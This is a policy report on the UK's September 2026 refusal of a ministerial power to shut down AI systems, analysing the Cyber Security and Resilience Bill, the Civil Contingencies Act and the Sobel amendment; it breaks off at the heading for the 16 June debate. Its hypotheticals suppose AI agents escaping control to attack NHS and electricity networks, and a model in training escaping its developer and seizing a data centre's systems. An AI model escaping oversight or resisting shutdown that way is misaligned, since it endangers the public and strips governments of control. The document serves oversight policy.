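# The UK government's refusal of an emergency power to shut down AI, September 2026

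## What was proposed, what was refused, and how the technology and the law work

On 11 September 2026 Andy Burnham's government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch", a legal power for ministers to order an AI system, or the data centre running it, to shut down in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed the power in the House of Commons with the support of MPs from several parties. In the House of Lords the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the independent peer Baroness Kidron had put forward a similar text. Both proposals were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill), a government measure already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). The government has a majority in the Commons,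 so amendments that ministers oppose seldom survive there. Its refusal rested on the claim that cutting Britain off from a model does nothing to stop people building or misusing it elsewhere.

### How an AI model runs

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a set of files, consisting mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer produces these weights by training the model on large amounts of data. To run the model, a company copies the files onto specialised chips in a data centre, a building full of computers. A large model can occupy many chips, and a popular one runs as many copies in several buildings, often in several countries. When somebody in Leeds types a question on a laptop, the text travels over the internet to one of those copies, and the chips there do almost all the computing before the answer is sent back.

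A model need not run in the country where people use it. Critics of the kill switch point out in Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) that the United States hosts many of the data centres that run advanced models. A customer may not know where the model is. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot gives the example of a European firm that moves its AI work into a data centre in Frankfurt while its application still calls a model in another country. A British hospital could likewise depend on a model abroad even if all its own machines were in Slough.

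The weight files can also be copied to other computers. A developer that keeps its weights secret controls every copy, barring theft. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, so anybody with suitable computers can run a private copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Most frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have secret weights, so a government could at least address an order to the company that controls them.

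### Four things called a kill switch

People in the British debate used "kill switch" for several different acts. The distinction matters because an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

The smallest kind of shutdown is to stop one running copy of a model. An engineer does this by ending a program or turning off a server. AI companies can do this whenever they like, and so can a customer whose AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers) has started deleting the wrong files. Every other copy keeps running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies could turn off individual servers, but that powerful systems run across many computers and no single off switch exists. It also reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade them.

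A company can also withdraw a model by no longer serving it from any of its machines, which cuts off users everywhere at once. This takes the company's cooperation, or an order from a government it has to obey. According to a law firm's article, NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the US government forced Anthropic in June 2026 to turn off its newest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, for fear that someone could turn them into weapons, and British users lost them without warning. If that account is right, a kill switch already exists, and the US government controls it. Withdrawal would not work on an open-weight model, since the developer has no control over other people's copies.

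Blocking access within one country cuts off users there but leaves the model running for everyone else. The company might turn away customers with British accounts or British internet addresses, or the state might order internet providers to stop the traffic. People inside the country can often get round the block by routing their connection through another country. Such a block would keep a British office from using a model, but it would do much less against an attack that an AI agent launches on British networks from a server abroad, because the attacker does not need to use the connections that British customers use to reach the model.

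The crudest method is to cut the power to a data centre, which stops every copy of every model in the building along with everything else running there. The government's factsheet *Data centres*, last updated in March 2026, describes an accident that shows how disruptive this could be. In the heatwave of July 2022, two data centres serving one NHS trust failed, and most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down with them. The trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. Ten operators take 80% of the British industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity, so a minister who ordered a large shared site to close would probably disrupt many organisations unconnected with the AI. Closing a site that ran only AI models would disrupt fewer others.

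Both British amendments would have left ministers to create, through later regulations, a power to shut down data centres and stop AI systems. Both would also have required operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order. Sobel's version, which Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces from the parliamentary record, covered data centres and AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre". The Lords version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), replaced those words with AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", meaning available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to those who run essential services. It also placed duties on the companies that deploy such systems. That brought it closer to an order to withdraw a model, because a minister could have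 given orders to the company as well as to the data centre's owner.

Neither text mentioned blocking access, although each had a catch-all allowing "any other action necessary" to control the risk where someone had broken the rules or was about to. Yet the government talked about blocking access when it refused. In practice, a shutdown order could have had the same effect in Britain as a block. If a minister had ordered an American company to shut down a model running in Virginia, the company might well have cut off its British customers and carried on serving everyone else. For a model running in a British data centre, the order would have shut down at least the copies there. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group that worked with Sobel on the text, presents the power in those narrower terms, as one over data centres in the UK.

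### The Bill and whom it regulates

The Bill is a cyber security measure that originally had little to do with AI. When the Lords first debated it, on 14 July 2026, the Conservative peer the Earl of Effingham complained that AI did not appear to feature in it, according to the record at Westminster Brief. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled an amendment on AI security incidents on 19 October. The Bill is meant to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, the only British cyber security rules that apply across different sectors of the economy. They cover drinking water, health, energy, transport and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. Organisations in these sectors must take proportionate measures to protect their computer systems,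 report serious incidents and answer to one of 12 regulators.

The NIS Regulations came from European Union law, and after Britain left the Union ministers no longer had suitable powers to amend them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) record that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handled 204 incidents of national significance in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. They also show that organisations reported 13 incidents under the NIS Regulations in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. Organisations had to report an incident only if it was already causing significant disruption, so they did not have to report an intruder who had got in but not yet caused any.

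Under the Bill regulated organisations would have to notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72, and incidents that have not yet done their damage would count. The Bill also extends the rules to more kinds of organisation. Besides data centres, these are:

- medium and large managed service providers, firms that run other organisations' IT for them;
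- companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of electrical load in consumers' appliances, such as car chargers;
- "critical suppliers", which a regulator may designate one by one, whatever their size, if an incident at the supplier could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life.

The minister who introduced the Bill in the Lords illustrated the last group with Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests samples for NHS hospitals. Criminals locked its files in 2024, and the attack delayed 11,000 appointments.

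The list does not include AI developers. A developer might count as a provider of a "relevant digital service", the category that includes search engines and cloud computing, but this was uncertain enough that Kidron tabled a separate amendment to ask whether the category covered chatbots and the language models behind them. The Bill clearly covered AI infrastructure only in its data centre provisions, which partly explains why the kill switch amendments built on them.

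The Bill covers data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt. This is the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. One megawatt is roughly the average electricity use of three thousand British homes. The threshold is 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre, one whose sole purpose is to provide IT for the organisation that owns or manages it, so a bank's 2-megawatt server hall for its own use is not covered. Operators based outside Britain are covered if they provide the service there. The Bill exempts data centres run by the intelligence agencies, and commercial ones that handle secret or top secret material for the government. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the rest. It was originally going to share the job with the department, which gave up its part during the Commons committee stage.

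Electrical power is a convenient measure because it is hard to hide and easy to check, but it is a poor guide to what a building's computers are doing. In committee on 5 February 2026 the minister defended the thresholds, saying they were set to catch the data centres "whose disruption could have the greatest impact" without burdening small operators (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Kidron was not satisfied and proposed that Ofcom should be able to bring a data centre of any size under the rules if an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Without such a test, a small site supplying a hospital could still be covered as a critical supplier, but only if a regulator designated it individually.

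The choice of threshold matters little for frontier models, because the sites that train and serve them draw far more than 10 megawatts. It matters more for open-weight models, which can run on a few machines in a building that no regulator has on record. Both kill switch amendments took their definition of "data centre" from the paragraph that sets these thresholds. That paragraph also defines the service without reference to size, so it is unclear whether a minister could have ordered a site below the thresholds to close.

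### How an amendment becomes law

A bill goes through the same stages in each House. First reading is a formality, and second reading is a debate on the principle. A committee then examines the text line by line, the whole House considers it again at report stage, and third reading is the last stage. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the dates of the Bill's progress up to the refusal. The government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and a committee of MPs finished examining it on 24 February 2026. Report stage and third reading took place on 16 June. The Lords held their second reading on 14 July and began their committee stage on 1 September.

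Report stage is the main chance for MPs who did not sit on the committee to change the Bill. Any member may table an amendment or a new clause, as Sobel did. The Speaker selects which proposals the House will debate and groups them by subject, so one debate may cover a dozen or more. Time is short, and many proposals get a few minutes' attention and no vote. A new clause enters the Bill only if the House agrees to it.

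The Lords used a Grand Committee for this Bill, which sits outside the main chamber. Any peer may attend and speak, but there are no votes, and a single objection is enough to stop an amendment. Peers therefore use the stage to find out the government's position. They table an amendment, listen to the minister's answer, withdraw the amendment and decide whether to bring it back at report stage, when the House can vote. The government refused the kill switch before report stage, so peers knew ministers' position before they could vote on the proposal.

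In the Commons, the governing party's whips tell its MPs how to vote, and nearly all of them comply. In November 2026, for example, the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan proposed an amendment to another bill to exempt more skilled workers from his own government's new immigration rules. The House rejected it by 368 votes to 44, as Quinn reports in *Mahmood's immigration crackdown clears Commons despite Labour backbench rebellion*. Labour MPs had more success by pressing ministers before a vote. Earlier that month, their objections had led ministers to drop a longer wait for settlement for some lower-paid workers.

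No party has a majority in the Lords, and governments lose votes there fairly often. But when the bill returns to the Commons, the government can use its majority there to remove the Lords' changes. The bill then passes between the Houses until they agree on one text, and the unelected Lords usually give way. A backbencher or peer has a better chance of success by persuading ministers to table a version of the idea themselves. Ministers were willing to alter this Bill, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments. By the time of those amendments, the government had abolished the department that drafted the Bill and handed the work to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

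Arab48 judged that the refusal of 11 September made the proposal less likely to become law but did not end its passage through Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

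## Before the amendments: what emergency powers the government already had

In September 2026 a minister could probably have ordered a British data centre to shut down an AI system, but only with emergency powers that no government had ever used. Those powers are in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general law for disasters. Part 4 of the Bill contained a power better suited to the job, but it was not yet law. Sobel, a supporter of the kill switch, told MPs on 2 June 2026 that Britain did not have the "sovereign capability to pull the plug" on a dangerous AI cyber-attack, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter, argued that no clear power existed.

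To test those claims, suppose that an AI agent is running on a customer's servers in a commercial data centre in Slough that is well above the Bill's 1-megawatt threshold. The agent has got into the network of an NHS hospital trust and is locking doctors out of patients' records. Nobody yet knows whether a criminal sent it or its owner has lost control of it. Ministers would need a legal power only if the company that runs the data centre refused to disconnect the servers, or wanted a binding order before cutting off its customer.

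### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare covers only death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and the disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The list doesn't mention AI, but the definition depends on the harm rather than its cause, so an AI agent that locked doctors out of records would be disrupting health services.

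It is harder to say whether the harm would be widespread enough. Part 2 applies to serious damage in the United Kingdom or in one of its nations or regions. Part 1, which deals with local planning, has a looser test that covers damage in "a place in the United Kingdom". This difference suggests that trouble at one hospital is not enough for Part 2. A government lawyer could reply that a large trust treats patients from a whole region, and that an agent inside one NHS network may soon be inside others. I doubt lawyers would agree on this in the first hours of an incident, when they would know least about how far the agent had spread.

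The government must also satisfy three conditions: an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen; new legal provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it; and the need is urgent. The Act leaves the data centre company little room to object that ministers should use some other law instead. New provision counts as necessary if relying on an existing law would risk serious delay, if the existing law might not be effective enough, or if ministers cannot find out in time whether it applies. Confusion about the government's other powers would therefore strengthen its case for using this one. The company would do better to offer to cooperate, because it would be hard for the government to show that an order was necessary if the servers were already off.

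The monarch usually makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order made on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations themselves. Whoever makes them must declare the regulations appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. The government should consult the devolved administrations if the regulations affect Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, but a minister can skip this when time is short.

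The law clearly allows the regulations to do anything an Act of Parliament could do, with a few exceptions. They can let a minister give orders, in writing or orally, and make it a crime to disobey. They can ban specified activities and let officials seize or destroy property, with or without compensation. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and no offence they create can carry more than three months in prison. In the hospital example, regulations could authorise a minister to telephone the data centre and order the company to disconnect the agent's servers, and could authorise officials to enter and disconnect them if the company refused.

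Any such order would have to be proportionate to the emergency. A minister would struggle to justify closing the whole building if disconnecting one customer would have been enough, especially if other hospitals kept their records there. The Act treats emergency regulations as subordinate legislation for human rights purposes, so a court could strike them down, which it could not do to an Act of Parliament.

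Emergency regulations expire after 30 days at most, although the government can make new ones. Ministers must put all such regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can also amend them or end them early. If either House is on a long break, it must return within five days. The order to the data centre would therefore take effect before Parliament voted on it, and the company could switch the servers back on if Parliament rejected it.

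Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, told a Lords committee on 16 July 2026 that she did not think anyone had ever used the powers in this form. Roger Hargreaves, the official who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, agreed, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Ministers therefore handled both the Covid-19 pandemic and the Synnovis attack without them. This suggests that a government would hesitate to use the powers for the first time over one hospital trust. It does not prove that they are unusable, because ministers had public health laws to use instead during the pandemic.

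The Act also makes no provision for preparing to shut down an AI system in an emergency. Ministers cannot make emergency regulations until an emergency is at least about to occur, so they could not use Part 2 to make data centres install shutdown equipment or rehearse its use in advance. Both kill switch amendments would have allowed this, including the one proposed by Sobel, who cited the Act as a precedent.

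Part 1 contains a smaller power, which needs no emergency regulations. In UK Parliament's original text of the Act, a minister may order certain listed bodies, mainly public ones such as councils, police forces and NHS trusts, to carry out their own functions to prevent an emergency or limit its effects. If there is no time for a formal order, the minister can give a written direction, which lasts up to 21 days. A minister might use this power to make the hospital trust disconnect its network from the internet, but not to make a private data centre company do anything. Ministers can add organisations to the list, but an order could still only require an added organisation to perform a function it already had.

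### Part 4 of the Bill

Part 4 would let the Secretary of State give a direction, a legally binding order, to an organisation regulated under the Bill. The UK Government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, describes its purpose as dealing with "imminent or live threats" to national security. The Secretary of State could direct both the hospital trust and the data centre in the invented case. A minister could send a direction by email, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*, and would not first have to write regulations, so the power would be faster to use than the 2004 Act.

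Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, explained the power to the Commons committee on 10 February 2026, saying that the government lacked powers to make regulated organisations take the necessary action against cyber threats to national security (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*). Taken literally, that overlooks the 2004 Act, but Narayan was probably thinking of powers that ministers could use without declaring an emergency.

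Clause 43 contains the main power. A direction under it may include a requirement about "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities or modifying services". TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) gives the text of an amendment by the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick that would have made the clause refer expressly to disabling hardware and software. Narayan replied that the existing words covered this, and that the clause only listed examples of what a direction could require. Chadwick withdrew the amendment.

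The exchange matters for AI because the clause mentions disabling goods and facilities, but only modifying services. A server is plainly goods or a facility. A company that sells access to a model over the internet would call that a service, and might argue that shutting it down goes further than modifying it. The argument is not strong, because the list only gives examples and courts sometimes consult what a minister told Parliament when the words of an Act are ambiguous. A minister could also avoid the problem by ordering the company to disable the servers.

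A more serious difficulty is that the power limits whom the minister could order. According to Narayan, it applies where an organisation's own network and information systems have been compromised or are threatened with compromise. In the invented case, the compromised systems belong to the hospital trust. A minister could direct the trust to disconnect its infected machines, which would protect patients' records, but the agent would keep running and could attack another hospital.

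The condition would clearly apply if the agent had broken into the computers that control the data centre's building. If a customer had simply rented space and started the agent there, the data centre's own systems might be working perfectly, and the company could say that nobody had compromised them. The government might answer that a hostile agent threatens the building in which it runs, and a court might accept that. A kill switch would depend on that reading, but the wording, as Narayan explained it, fits the victim of an attack better than the site that hosts the attacker. A direction could reach the business that launched the agent only if the Bill regulated that business too, and the Bill does not clearly regulate AI developers.

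The minister would also have to show that the direction was necessary for national security. Narayan gave the example of an energy company that has to remove a hostile state from its network. The Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked about a wind farm with hidden switches that a foreign power could trigger, and Narayan said the power was broadly meant for that sort of situation. Both examples involve a foreign state, but an agent that has escaped its owner's control has none behind it. Courts usually give ministers wide latitude on national security, and an attack spreading through the NHS would probably qualify. A brief failure at one hospital might not, even though it would count as a disruption of health services under the 2004 Act.

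Jopp also asked what would happen if a company told the minister that a direction would not work. Narayan expected the two sides to talk first, and said penalties would be available if the company still did not comply. The maximum penalty is £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater. That would frighten most companies, but the government must first issue a notice and give the company a chance to put things right, so a fine would come some weeks too late to help the hospital that night. Emergency regulations could allow officials to take over the servers.

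Narayan's account suggests that a direction would last as long as the threat. He said that a direction might forbid a company to report a security risk while it was fixing the problem. He did not describe a vote by Parliament like the one that emergency regulations need within seven days. Parliament would instead see a copy of the direction, though the committee spent some time discussing whether it would. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, asked how anyone would know about a direction that the government kept secret on national security grounds, and suggested sending such directions to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Narayan assured him that directions would come before Parliament.

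The minister was more cautious in a letter on 19 February. Laying copies before Parliament was the "default position", but where national security prevented it, the government "could" let members read a direction in a private room or brief individual shadow ministers. Spencer complained on 24 February that "could" was not the same as "will", according to TheyWorkForYou's record of the committee's sitting. The complaint was fair, because a minister who used Part 4 to stop an AI system might face less scrutiny than one who used the 2004 Act, even though the company would receive much the same order.

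Two other powers in the Bill are less direct. The UK Government's *Power to direct regulators* describes the first, under which the Secretary of State could direct a regulator to respond to a threat to national security. In the invented case, a minister might have Ofcom warn every data centre to look for copies of the agent. The second, in clause 29, lets ministers write new security rules for regulated organisations. One purpose of such rules, according to UK Parliament's memorandum on the Bill's delegated powers, is to reduce the harm when someone compromises a system. A lawyer could argue that this covers a duty to install shutdown equipment. But Narayan told the committee that the clause was "not a carte blanche". Rules of that importance would also need a consultation and the approval of both Houses, so they would be no use in a crisis that had already begun.

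### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report

A year before the refusal, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, concluded that the government was not ready for an AI emergency. Longterm Wiki's *AI* dates the Centre's report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, to 30 September 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the central finding, that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Nathan Gevao's summary for the firm, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre also considered the existing safeguards "imperfect and fragile" because they relied heavily on voluntary promises by AI companies.

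Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that in a crisis officials would have to rely on laws 20 or 50 years old that Parliament never intended for this technology. They might pull these levers and find that they were "not really attached to anything", when they needed action within hours. The 2004 Act is about 20 years old, and nobody has tested it on an AI company. But its powers are so broad that the Centre's finding goes too far if it means that ministers had no legal authority to act. The finding is more convincing as a claim about readiness. An official with the authority to stop the agent in Slough would still have to learn which servers it was using, and the 2004 Act gives AI companies no standing duty to report an incident.

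The Centre modelled its plan on Britain's strategy for biological threats, in which the government tries to anticipate and prevent outbreaks but also prepares to respond to them. Many of its 34 proposals were for an AI bill that Labour had promised. Under the proposals, AI companies would have to report serious incidents and would take part in regular exercises with the government. In an emergency, ministers could demand information from the companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. In the invented case, a minister could order the developer of the model behind the agent to cut off the customer's account, wherever its servers were.

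Shaffer Shane presented the plan as an alternative to regulating the models, which the Trump administration regarded as hostile to American business. Britain would accept that companies would release more dangerous models than it might like, and prepare for the consequences. Arguably, this leaves the government to act only after something has gone wrong. A study the government commissioned from the research organisation RAND, published in July 2025, gave developers more of the responsibility. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, the study said developers should prepare rapid ways to contain a system that escapes control, and governments should consider requiring them to report such events.

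The promised AI bill did not follow. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than one "big all-encompassing bill". Britain still had no legislation specific to AI when the Library published its briefing for a debate in January 2026. The closest thing to a shutdown rule was in 2024 guidance for regulators, which had no statutory force but called it "vital" to be able to intervene in an AI system's operations and potentially interrupt them.

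By summer 2026 the government was reconsidering some of these gaps. Hargreaves told the Lords committee in July that officials were examining whether they had enough powers over all critical infrastructure, and over private companies whose decisions might lead to an emergency. The review of the 2004 Act, due in 2027, will consider these questions. On 4 September, a week before the refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

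## May and June 2026: the shutdown amendment in the House of Commons

The promised AI bill had not been introduced, so anyone who wanted a shutdown power had to attach it to a bill already before Parliament. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, chose the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A new session of Parliament had begun, and the government brought the Bill back at report stage on 14 May, according to UK Parliament. Sobel's proposal became new clause 12, which used the term "last-resort powers" rather than "kill switch".

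Eleven other MPs signed the amendment. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists seven Labour members, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler; two Conservatives, Sir Desmond Swayne and the former science minister George Freeman; Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru; and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Twelve signatures out of a possible 650 put little pressure on a government with a majority, but the amendment had cross-party support.

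ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with Sobel on the proposal, is a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The group wants legislators to treat it as a threat to national security and to pass binding rules for the most powerful AI. Sobel wrote later in the year that more than 125 parliamentarians supported that call. ControlAI also campaigns in Germany, Canada and the United States, where politicians of both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act when Fortune (2026) covered the group in July. In line with this campaign, the promoters of new clause 12 presented it as a defence against superintelligence, although most of its wording dealt with cyber-attacks.

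### The emergency test

New clause 12 would have allowed regulations giving ministers a power to shut down AI, as A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* correctly described. Ministers would not have had that power on the day the Bill became law. Under clause 29, the regulations would have needed a consultation and the approval of both Houses, and the government could have chosen not to make them.

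Under the regulations, the Secretary of State could have ordered a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency". That meant having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there was a "security or operational compromise" of one or more relevant computer systems;
- an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

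As introduced, the Bill defines a compromise broadly, to include unauthorised access, lost data and anything that makes a system less available or reliable. The definition also covers anything that "enables" unauthorised access, so an unrepaired flaw in a company's software might count before an attacker had found it. A system is relevant if an essential activity, such as supplying electricity, relies on it. A system connected to it is also relevant if a problem in one would increase the risk to the other.

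The definition of an AI system was wide enough to cover an email spam filter. The words "used or deployed" narrowed the scope considerably, because the system had to be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to those who run essential services. The clause put no figure on "substantial". It covered AI acting by itself or on a person's instructions, which was sensible because officials may not know which it is in the first hours of an attack.

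The clause defined a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. Sobel told MPs that this matched the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's public list of the most serious risks to the country. The clause did not mention the register, and its wording may have set a lower threshold. Large-scale disruption of essential services would have been enough even if nobody died, and a minister could have argued that the Synnovis attack on NHS laboratories qualified.

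The power was a last resort in name only, since the clause did not require the minister to try milder measures first or to show that a shutdown was necessary. By contrast, a direction under Part 4 of the Bill must be "necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security". Courts would probably have expected a minister using Sobel's power to act proportionately anyway, and the regulations could have added the requirement. But the clause itself did not limit the order to the data centre where the offending AI was running.

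### Equipment, offences and appeals

The regulations would have had to impose duties on the operators of data centres used to train, deploy or run AI systems. Operators would have needed equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the order, and would have had to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a site could not have reopened until its operator had reported the incident and taken steps to stop it happening again. These standing duties were the most useful part of the proposal, since the Civil Contingencies Act has no equivalent.

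Failure to carry out these duties would have been a criminal offence, though the clause set no punishment. The clause did not expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown order. Officials could have closed premises or turned off systems themselves, but only if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence, had committed it or might be about to. On a literal reading, an operator that had installed all the required equipment and held every exercise could have refused a real order without committing an offence, and officials would have had no power to step in. However, the list of duties was open-ended, so the regulations could have added a duty to obey.

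The High Court's role had a similar flaw. Sobel told the Commons that any operator who received an order would have an immediate right to go to the court, which could confirm, change or cancel it and award compensation. Under the amendment's text, that right arose only when officials used their enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the minister's order at once would have had to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions, in which compensation is rare. Operators would also have had no chance to object in advance. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government would have to give them as much notice as possible, but the clause required written notice of "the action taken", which could arrive after the shutdown.

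Parliament would have received a report within seven days of any order, and the minister would have had to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause gave neither House a vote that could end the shutdown and set no expiry date for orders. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act, by contrast, lapse unless both Houses approve them.

Ministers would also have had to issue guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their own powers to help. A council might, for instance, have asked about shutdown equipment before approving a new data centre. The government would have had to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of an AI emergency, even if ministers had never made the regulations creating the switch.

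Backbenchers do not have the government's specialist drafters, and when ministers accept a backbench idea, they usually have their own lawyers rewrite it. The gaps over offences and appeals were the kind a rewrite would fix. The definition of an emergency was a bigger problem, because it determined which dangers the power covered.

### An agent in a British data centre

Suppose an AI agent on rented servers in a British data centre had broken into the network of a large electricity company. Under the amendment, the network would have counted as relevant because the company provides an essential service, and the break-in would have counted as a compromise. If the agent had reached controls that could black out a region, the risk would have counted as catastrophic, and the minister would not have had to wait for a blackout before acting.

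Whether the agent was "used or deployed" is much less clear. If it ran on a popular commercial model, the minister could have said that the AI system was the model, which many people in Britain use. But a criminal might prefer a private copy of an open-weight model, altered to remove its safeguards and not made available to anyone else. The minister would then have had to argue that the "AI system" was the published model in general, and the operator's lawyers could have replied that the altered copy was a different system with one user.

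A court might well have sided with the minister, since Sobel plainly intended to cover an attack of this sort. Oddly, though, a clause about AI-driven attacks fitted a public chatbot better than a criminal's private weapon. It was probably worded that way to spare small and harmless systems, but the catastrophic-risk condition already excluded them.

The clause placed duties only on data centre companies, not on their customers or the AI developer. Many of these companies rent out space and power and do not know what their customers' machines are doing. A company that could not tell which servers held the agent might have had to cut off the whole customer, or the whole building. Regular exercises would at least have exposed this problem before an emergency.

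### The same agent running abroad

If the agent had been running in a data centre in Virginia and the electricity company's network had been in Britain, the result of the emergency test would have been much the same. The compromised network would still have been in Britain, and the Bill defines a data centre, without geographical limit, as a structure that houses computing equipment and provides its power, cooling and security.

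The minister would have had difficulty finding somebody to order, because Clause 29 regulations can impose requirements only on organisations that carry on an essential activity in the United Kingdom or supply something critical to one. These organisations can have their headquarters anywhere, and the Bill expressly allows the regulations to require them to take measures outside the country. If the Virginia site belonged to a cloud company that also ran large data centres in Britain, the regulations might therefore have let the minister order the company to switch off the servers there. The company would have risked losing British property and customers if it refused.

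If the site's owner had no business in Britain, the minister would have had nobody to order. Even if it did, British officials could not have entered the building, and the American government might have told the company to ignore the order. A minister in that position would do better to contact the American government. The British government could still have told the electricity company to disconnect its network without using a kill switch.

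### A dangerous model still in training

The clause was weakest on the subject of its promoters' boldest claim. In one hypothetical case, a developer is training a model in Britain, and early tests suggest it could break into almost any network in the country. The model has not attacked anything, and the public cannot use it yet.

Sobel had told MPs on 2 June that the kill switch would cover AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*, 2026). He said the government could use it when things went wrong or when there was enough evidence that they would. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, made the same claim on X. According to Computer Weekly, Miotti said the power would help where the government had reason to believe that superintelligent AI was "being developed on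 UK soil".

The text does not support this. It allowed for a future catastrophe but required an existing compromise, and the model in this example has compromised nothing. A compromise includes anything that "enables" unauthorised access. Those words more naturally describe a software flaw or a stolen password, though a lawyer might argue that they also cover a model able to break into the electricity network.

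Even if a court accepted that argument, the model would also have to be "used or deployed", and a model in training is normally not available to the public or to those who run essential services. The minister would therefore have struggled to order a shutdown even in the scenario ControlAI fears most, in which a model escapes its developer's control during training and takes over the data centre's own systems. Those systems are relevant under the Bill, so the takeover would be a compromise, perhaps a catastrophic one, but nobody would have released the model.

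The Bill left one way round this, because it treats a company that runs a data centre of 10 megawatts or more for its own use as an operator of an essential service. If the developer trained the model in such a data centre, the minister could have argued that the model was available to an operator of an essential service, namely the developer. The power would then have depended on whether the developer owned its data centre or rented space in someone else's, which Sobel is very unlikely to have intended.

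The clause dealt with development in two other places. Data centres that trained AI systems would have had to install the shutdown equipment and hold the exercises, although the minister could not normally have ordered them to use the equipment until a model had been released. The six-monthly reports would have had to cover the development of AI that could escape human oversight, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

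ControlAI suggested that this last passage could become the first definition of superintelligence in law. That was a generous reading, because the passage only specified what ministers should cover in a report, and no order, duty or offence would have depended on it. The passage also named superintelligent AI as just one example of a wider group of dangerous systems, using the word "including", which ControlAI's account left out.

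Sobel's new clause could have covered compromises that were only likely, and therefore unreleased models, because clause 29 of the Bill allows regulations that reduce the risk of a compromise before one happens. Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel later introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence.

### The debate of 16 June

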